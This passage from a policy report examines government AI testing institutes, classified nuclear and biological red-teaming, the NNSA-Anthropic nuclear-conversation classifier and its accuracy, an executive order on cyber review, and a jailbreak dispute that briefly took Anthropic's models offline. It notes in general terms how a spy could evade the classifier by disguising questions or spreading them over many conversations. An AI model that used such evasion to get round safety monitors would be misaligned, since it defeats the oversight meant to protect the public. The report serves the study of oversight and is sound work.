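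Chris Fall replaced Burns in April. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so his experience was in government research rather than in building frontier models. He resigned in July, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting head. Earlier that month, the White House had announced the participants in Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses. The list included the Department of Commerce but not CAISI.

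CAISI kept working through these changes, signing three access agreements in May and publishing its incident practices in October. But a director negotiates with developers and other agencies, and a new one has to rebuild those relationships. AISI has also changed directors. Adam Beaumont held the post in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete has since replaced him. AISI has had more continuity below that level, where Jade Leung became chief technology officer in May 2024 and vice-chair in 2026.

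The federal staff cuts of 2025 had already made jobs at NIST less secure. The agency dismissed some of its probationary staff, who have weaker job protection because they are new to their posts. The centre was barely a year old, so it was bound to have many recent recruits.

CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so a commerce secretary could presumably close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for Congress to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. That would protect the centre from closure and help it recruit people who don't want to join a temporary project. Congress would also have to legislate to protect the director from dismissal or guarantee a budget.

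### Possible remedies

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. Special rules already let NIST pay some senior scientists above the ordinary scale, and IFP recommends that CAISI use them. No government will match the most generous offers from developers, but AISI's recruitment shows that it doesn't need to. Narrowing the gap might keep people for four years instead of two, and the extra two years help a good deal when an institute has spent months teaching someone to build cyber ranges.

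Secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee for a fixed period, are quicker to arrange. IFP suggests borrowing staff from partner agencies and through an existing federal exchange scheme, but considers this insufficient even for a limited CAISI. The lending agency will eventually want its people back. Staff seconded from developers would bring scarcer knowledge, but they would have obvious conflicts of interest and would learn what is in the tests.

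Shared tools save the most work for the least money. Several national institutes already use Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could significantly lower costs for new testing firms. In June 2026, AISI released an "Engineering Playbook" with other parts of its research system. But test questions are harder to share than software, so each institute still needs people who can write new tasks and judge whether those tasks measure the right thing.

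Contractors can supply skills that an institute needs only occasionally. AISI built the "Zero Energy" range with SpecterOps, whose staff would be hard to hire at government salaries. But the institute remains responsible for the result, and AISI missed the router error when it checked the range. An institute therefore still needs a technical team with enough expertise to find contractors' mistakes as well as its own. Contractors may also work for the developers whose models they help to test, so an institute should ask about this before signing a contract.

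IFP also proposes outside funding. A bill before Congress, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects. This money would be more flexible than a yearly appropriation. But it would also let developers help fund the centre that tests them, so the foundation would need to keep donors out of decisions about which models to test and what to publish.

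Compulsory fees would avoid that problem, because a developer could not pay less if it disliked a result. Drug regulators already charge companies for reviewing their products. A fee for each new frontier model would also make the budget grow with the workload, and even $1 million per model would be small compared with the cost of developing one. But under the current voluntary agreements, a developer could avoid the fee by withholding its model from testing. A law imposing fees would therefore also have to make testing compulsory, or the fees would penalise the companies that cooperate.

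## Testing with classified knowledge: nuclear, biological and intelligence agencies

An institute with enough money can hire people to build a cyber range, but a good test of nuclear weapons knowledge also needs information that governments keep secret. Suppose a model gives a confident answer to a question about weapons design. A university physicist can check the parts that are in textbooks, but only someone who knows the secret facts can tell whether the rest would help a weapons programme or waste years of its time. The developer's staff can't grade the answer, and they don't know which questions to ask. The questions may also be secret, because a good one shows where the difficult problems are.

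The state has less of an advantage in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published research and university scientists can grade many of a model's answers. But it has secure laboratories, and its intelligence agencies know something about what hostile groups have tried. They also know what methods foreign hackers use, which helps testers design realistic cyber exercises.

### Testing a private model without sharing the secrets

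Governments and developers have several ways to work around the secrecy, and they can combine them:

- The developer can get security clearances for some of its staff. OpenAI promised that cleared researchers would review how the American nuclear weapons laboratories use its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Cleared staff can discuss a problem in full, but not with the uncleared colleagues who may have to fix it.
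- The developer can supply a copy of the model to run on a government network, if the network has suitable hardware. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others.
- Government experts can run the test alone and tell the developer only their verdict, for example that a certain kind of answer is a concern. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the answer may then have to block a whole subject, including harmless questions from students.
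- Testers can replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. They can publish the result, but they can't be sure how well it predicts performance on the real task.

### Anthropic and the US nuclear agency

In April 2024, under a partnership with Anthropic, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. The public had been able to use that model since June 2024, so NNSA's findings could lead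 to a fix but came too late to delay the launch.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings from NNSA's examination of Claude. It planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

The partners then built something they could describe in public. On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, for discussions of nuclear technology. It is meant to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) put it. Anthropic described how the partners built it:

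1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year.
2. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of warning signs that separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time, much like a spam filter.
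4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic made improvements, and the partners repeated the process.

The test prompts were synthetic, which was a sensible way to protect both NNSA's classified information and the conversations of Anthropic's users. But NNSA has to leave a warning sign off its list if including it would reveal a secret, so the classifier probably can't detect some of the most sensitive subjects directly. It may still catch more general conversation around them.

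### What 96% accuracy means

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Since its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed, these figures also reveal *c*, the share of prompts that were concerning:

0.052 × c = 1 − 0.962, so c ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 220 were concerning and 80 harmless. The Wilson interval for the detection rate would run from about 91% to 97%, and no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 4.6%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because prompts generated from the same set of examples tend to resemble one another.

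A bigger problem is that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, while almost nobody who mentions nuclear technology to a chatbot is trying to build a weapon. The share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning is:

d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the share of all conversations that are concerning. If *f* is 1%, more than 99% of flags would be correct with the test's mix of prompts. But if only 10 in every 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning, the same classifier would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct.

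The detection rate may not hold in real use either. A careful spy would disguise a question or spread it over many conversations, whereas the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The classifier and its test were also both based on NNSA's knowledge, so a warning sign that NNSA overlooked could be missing from both. Anthropic did not say whether it calculated the final figures on new prompts. If it reused prompts it had used to improve the classifier, the figures overstate its accuracy.

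Anthropic has used the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Unlike in the test, it raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running. Their not knowing made this a better test, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and a real adversary might be subtler.

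Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well in real use, but published no error rates for that use. Reviewing flagged conversations could reveal false alarms, but not how many concerning conversations the classifier had missed.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each developer would have to retest its own version, because its users ask different questions. The method is also of little use for open-weight models, whose users can leave out the classifier.

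### The TRAINS Taskforce

NNSA's arrangement was with one developer. To bring government experts together for tests of several developers' models, CAISI, under its old name, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. President Biden had called for tests in classified settings the month before. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

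- CAISI, which chairs the taskforce.
- The Department of Defense, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US networks.
- The Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories. PNNL (2024), the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is one of them.
- The Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency.
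- The National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Members lend it specialists and equipment, and its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This gives CAISI expertise at little cost, since its small budget would not cover employing its own nuclear weapons designers.

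NIST wanted the TRAINS taskforce to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. In May 2026 NIST said that evaluators regularly give feedback through the taskforce, but it attributed no particular finding to the group. CAISI shares test results with developers in confidence, and one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to other national security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to a presentation by NIST (2026). Findings may therefore reach the people best placed to act on them, but will not be made public.

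### Biology at the national laboratories

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with a bioscience division, announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people with practical biology. Earlier experiments had used written tasks and limited the model to text. The new study was to take place in a laboratory, where participants could also use the model's vision and voice features. A person stuck halfway through a procedure could show the model what had gone wrong. OpenAI said that a new group at Los Alamos for assessing AI risks would lead the work.

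The researchers planned to use safe materials and standard laboratory tasks in place of dangerous ones, and to measure how much the model increased people's accuracy and the number of tasks they completed. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that it would assess experts, while Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described an initial experiment with someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology. The choice of participants matters because a model that helps beginners makes more people able to do harm, while one that mainly helps experts may enable the few who are already dangerous to do worse things.

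A study like this can show that a model is a good laboratory assistant, but not that the same help would be enough to make a biological weapon, which may require materials, skills and luck that the safe tasks leave out. The design needs few secrets, so a university could repeat the study and check the result. That makes it a better template for public testing than the nuclear work, at least where a harmless task can convincingly stand in for the dangerous one.

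### Britain's security agencies

AISI has closer links to the intelligence services than an ordinary research institute does. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped AISI with "Zero Energy" and after the July 2026 incident. NCSC staff know how attackers get into real networks, and they can use that knowledge to criticise a test without telling AISI how they learned it.

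AISI's access agreements can matter to agencies that want to use a model as well as to those that want to know its risks. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to it through AISI.

AISI's other security partners under the February 2025 plan are the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the Home Office. The laboratory's scientists specialise in subjects such as chemical and biological defence, and the Home Office is AISI's partner in the criminal misuse team. Some of that team's subjects are hard to test for legal reasons rather than because of secrecy. For example, a developer can't collect images of child sexual abuse to find out whether its model produces similar ones, because possessing them is a crime. Police and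 Home Office experts can advise on what offenders do and what testers may lawfully keep.

### Results that nobody outside can check

AISI disclosed the router error in "Zero Energy", so readers could take it into account. A classified test could contain an equally serious mistake, and nobody outside the agency would know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar objection to the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

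Agencies have good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, since publishing them could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. But that doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. NNSA and Anthropic published a detection rate and an account of their method without revealing anything about weapons. An agency could do the same for a red-teaming exercise by publishing the number of questions, how often two graders agreed and whether the model did better than its predecessor. Even a statement that a new model is no more useful than the last one would give the public more information than NNSA's tests of Claude have.

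The Federation also proposes getting a second opinion from research centres that work under contract to the Department of Defense, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. A second team could find a broken test or a careless grade. But because the government pays for it, the team would be less likely to report something embarrassing to the government, so reports to legislators with security clearances would be a useful addition.

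### Testers who also want the capability

The weapons laboratories have good reason to want a model that knows a lot about nuclear weapons. Commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's work because they lack the laboratories' data, a Sandia researcher says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. So Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore have built their own prototype. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting weights, which software averages into a single model. NNSA wants to be able to train such models on classified data.

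The remark about commercial models is mildly reassuring, since a model that disappoints weapons scientists probably doesn't contain many of their secrets. But it is weak evidence about the risk, because a model that is useless to an expert could still help a country that is just starting a weapons programme.

NNSA also wants to keep up with industry. On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for secret nuclear data, developed with Amazon Web Services. It will support the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for AI in science. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reported that NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, described his agency's part as running "the dark side of that". In a June memo, the president told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and form deeper partnerships with developers, according to *Trump memo pushes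 national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

An agency in this position might play down a danger in a model it hopes to use, or keep quiet about an ability that gives it an advantage. But it also has a strong incentive to find out what the model can do, which makes it good at elicitation. The best protection is to have separate offices test the model and use it, though both still answer to the same head. NNSA's statement about testing Claude came from Wendin Smith, who was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. An office whose job is to stop others from getting nuclear weapons has less reason to welcome a model that could help them do so.

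### Developers who sell to their testers

Developers want government contracts, and the agencies with the relevant secrets are among the biggest potential customers. Anthropic announced a partnership to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies one week before it announced NNSA's tests. OpenAI offered its models to about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. A developer with that much at stake may hesitate to dispute an agency's findings or refuse an unreasonable request.

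In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In response, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with up to six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy had begun to review all its contracts with the company and all its uses of Claude (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether NNSA's tests continued. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* that the order would discourage companies from speaking frankly to the government about how it should use their technology.

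The government also depended on Anthropic. Katz reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April despite the Pentagon's warning. By May the two sides were finalising a contract. A practical reason, according to The Decoder, was that Mythos could run on the older chips in the NSA's classified networks. But parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

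A dispute over military contracts should not determine whether nuclear experts can test a widely used model. Agencies and developers could make this less likely by keeping testing agreements separate from sales. CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic apparently survived the dispute, since CAISI announced its renegotiation a little over two months after Trump's order.

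## The United States review of models with advanced cyber capabilities

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second channel for testing unreleased models, separate from CAISI's agreements and limited to advanced cyber capabilities. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the order to models such as Claude Mythos that can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. One earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, and another, which Trump abandoned in May, would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version he signed is voluntary and allows up to 30 days.

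### Who decides what

The order put three officials in charge: the Treasury secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gave them until 1 August to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring cyber capabilities, set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*, and design a voluntary framework for developers to submit models.

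The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. In the White House text, "such a determination" follows a sentence about the threshold, so it could mean only that the director sets the threshold. Mondaq takes it to include the final say on which models meet the threshold. This reading is more practical, since somebody has to apply the threshold to each model.

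The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the benchmarks and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about the determination. Even the consulting role was added late, since an earlier draft did not mention NIST's director in that passage, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it notable that an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

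CAISI could still do some of the testing. Leaving out a centre that already tests unreleased models would be odd, and in August the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do. More recently, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

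### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Heron and wants to release it in the spring of 2027. Under the order, its path could look like this:

1. **11 January:** The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model, and officials run the classified benchmarks. They may share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate".
2. **22 January:** The NSA director decides that Heron is covered. The order sets no deadline for this decision, so the developer can't be sure of the date.
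3. **25 January:** The government gets access to Heron. Meanwhile, the developer and officials choose the *trusted partners* that will receive it early, such as a maker of hospital software and a supplier of control systems to water companies.
4. **24 February:** The 30 days end and the partners receive Heron. They use it to find and fix flaws in their own products.
5. **24 March:** The developer releases Heron to the public.

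The 30 days end when the model is released to partners. The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model to themselves, so the month in this example is the developer's choice.

If the testers discover on 20 February that Heron can take over a common type of bank server, the order does not specify what happens next. The developer can delay the release, add safeguards or carry on as planned. The benchmarks determine whether a model is capable enough to need a review, but the order sets no standard for whether it is safe enough to release. The order also does not specify whether the developer must return for another review if it trains Heron further in March.

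The review also gives the NSA up to a month with a model that can find software flaws nobody else knows about. The order subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, security and "use", but leaves their content to the framework. The public therefore cannot tell whether the NSA must report the flaws Heron finds for repair or may keep them secret for its own operations. If officials broke the rules, the developer could not sue under the order because it creates no enforceable rights, although a separate contract might.

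The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that a large collection of sensitive model details in federal systems would attract attackers. It adds that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or the review is too short.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies then met officials to discuss it. No agreement was announced, according to *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026), so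 it is not publicly known which developers have joined.

Politico reported, according to Campus Technology, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to continue A/B testing during development without government interference. In A/B testing, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares them. The White House agreed to the companies' request. This matters because a developer may try out many versions of a model, and reviewing each one would take far longer than 30 days.

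The framework reportedly covers only proprietary models, perhaps because officials can test open-weight models without permission once they are public. But an early review would be most useful for open-weight models with strong cyber capabilities, since their developers cannot withdraw them after release.

The White House has not named any release that went through the framework. It intervened in the June launches of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. In September it asked that new models be kept from British testers until it had reviewed them, which suggests that reviews were continuing, though perhaps outside the framework.

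Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked the administration on 3 August how it would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the dispute over British access could easily recur.

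Officials met several leading developers again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the deadlines officials announced afterwards concerned the separate White House Accord on companies' internal controls.

The White House could publish the list of participating companies, the appeals procedure and the time limit for a decision, even if the benchmark questions have to stay secret. Smaller developers would benefit most, since they have fewer contacts in Washington who can tell them whether the review applies to them.

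### How Anthropic's newest models went offline in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power and directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of the Mythos model, with extra safeguards. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

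Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, because the directive took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By Anthropic's account, the government never ordered it to cut off American customers, although that was the foreseeable result. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model, without mentioning that the restriction was on foreigners.

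#### The legal basis

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter or state its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under this law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

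If Commerce did use this power, it fits poorly with the reported worry about hacking, because a cyber attack is not ordinarily a weapon of mass destruction. The government may have had another legal argument or a different concern, but nobody can check without the letter.

#### The conflicting explanations

The letter did not give Anthropic details of the security concern. The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 users Mythos-level capabilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* cites a Financial Times report that other companies had also raised concerns.

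Anthropic did not deny that jailbreaks existed, but called them simple and said that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. Both sides could be right, because a jailbreak that is minor in a weak model is dangerous in one that can break into well-defended systems. The comparison therefore supports Anthropic's position only if the other models were about as capable as Fable 5. Neither side published the evidence needed to judge this.

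Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which had been in conflict with the administration since February over military uses of Claude. Just Security reports this suspicion but presents it as speculation. The February dispute was about the government's own use of the models, while the public explanation for the June directive concerned what foreigners might do with them. Two weeks after the directive, the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model, which makes a grudge against Anthropic a less convincing explanation for the whole policy, though it could still have made the government harsher with Anthropic.

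#### The settlement

The department first eased the controls in the last week of June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The Financial Times reported that he lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks in the model. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic called the outcome a "constructive resolution" but added that the industry needed a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the models had become safer by 30 June or the government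 had only become more confident in the company.

### Has the voluntary review become licensing?

Lutnick's word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the order, which states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics on both the left and the right argue that the administration has created such a requirement anyway.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 is their best evidence after Anthropic's. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green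 light" for a broad launch. In the same article, Conner argues that the restrictions on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, as describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

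The government can also pressure developers through federal contracts, research funding and access to classified work, but export controls seem to be stronger. Anthropic kept releasing models after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology in February, while the June directive immediately took its two newest models off the market.

The main argument on the other side is legal. A second article in Just Security points out that the order invokes no law that would let the government require permits, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require them without such a law. Under the order, a developer can skip the review or ignore its findings and still release the model. OpenAI also described the restriction on GPT-5.6 as a request, although *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* calls it a directive.

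The table compares the order with the government's conduct that summer.

| Feature of a licensing system | Executive Order 14409 | Practice in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer needs permission to release | No | OpenAI waited for a green light; Anthropic needed Commerce to lift its controls |
| Published standard for approval | No | No |
| Government can block a release | No | It could bar foreign users, which in Anthropic's case cut off everyone |
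| Developer can appeal | No procedure in the order | No procedure announced |

The legal argument is right about the order but does not determine what happens in practice. The order's ban on licensing applies only to the section about the review, and another section preserves every power that agencies already have. Commerce could therefore act against Anthropic without contradicting the order's text. Anthropic might have challenged the directive in court, but a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 18 days of negotiation.

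Still, "licensing system" overstates the evidence, which consists of the government's treatment of two developers within about a month, before the framework was complete. The timing suggests that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government and may have had other reasons. It also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The government's power to block a release also depends partly on whether the developer can verify its users' nationality. A developer that could do so could have kept serving Americans, though it would have lost its foreign customers and the help of its foreign staff.

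An ad hoc system like this can be worse for developers than formal licensing. A company that applies for an ordinary licence knows the requirements, gets a decision and can usually appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Conner accepts that the action against its models may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

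### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would keep the review voluntary. One is for federally funded research centres to give a second opinion on the classified tests. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use. A second opinion would take extra time and money, and it would help more with a faulty test than with an arbitrary decision, because the NSA director could overrule the assessors. Requiring the director to record the reasons would make it harder to overrule them.

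The other change concerns trusted partners. The order has no criteria for choosing them. A company that receives a powerful model a month before its rivals can repair its software first and may also gain a commercial advantage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in the selection against companies it is in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware. Conner imagines an administration giving a model to one political party before an election and denying it to the other.

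The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for access based on an organisation's function. One criterion might be that the organisation maintains software that many hospitals or power companies use. A political party would not qualify, and a company that met the criteria but did not get access could at least ask why. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the benchmarks.

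Neither change would have resolved the June dispute, which was about whether the safeguards on an already released model were good enough. To resolve it, the government and developers would need to agree on how to rate the seriousness of a jailbreak. The scale could account for how much skill the jailbreak requires, how many kinds of harmful request it works on, and what the model can do once its safeguards fail.

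## Government evaluations of Chinese models

The White House framework reportedly covers only models whose developers keep the weights private. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, publish their weights, and CAISI and AISI have tested some of these developers' models. American politicians have used the results to argue that companies should avoid Chinese models, so the choice of tests and comparisons is unusually important.

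### Testing without the developer's help

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. This meant Z.ai couldn't see the questions or change the model during the tests. But CAISI had no Z.ai engineers to tell it when a setting was wrong. To check its set-up, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used a prompt format that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

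A hosted service may behave differently from the model weights alone, because the company running it can add filters or hidden instructions. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and warned that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. Its findings therefore apply best to a company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Testers usually have to wait until the weights are public, when it is too late to prevent the release. Kimi K3 was a partial exception because Moonshot AI launched it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good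 at hacking* (2026). Such a delay also gives foreign testers some time, if they can use the service.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took a week, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release. In 72 hours, testers could run existing tests for jailbreaks and hijacking but would have little time to investigate odd results.

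### CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The table shows the percentage scores on eight of the benchmarks, taken from CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

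| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
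| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
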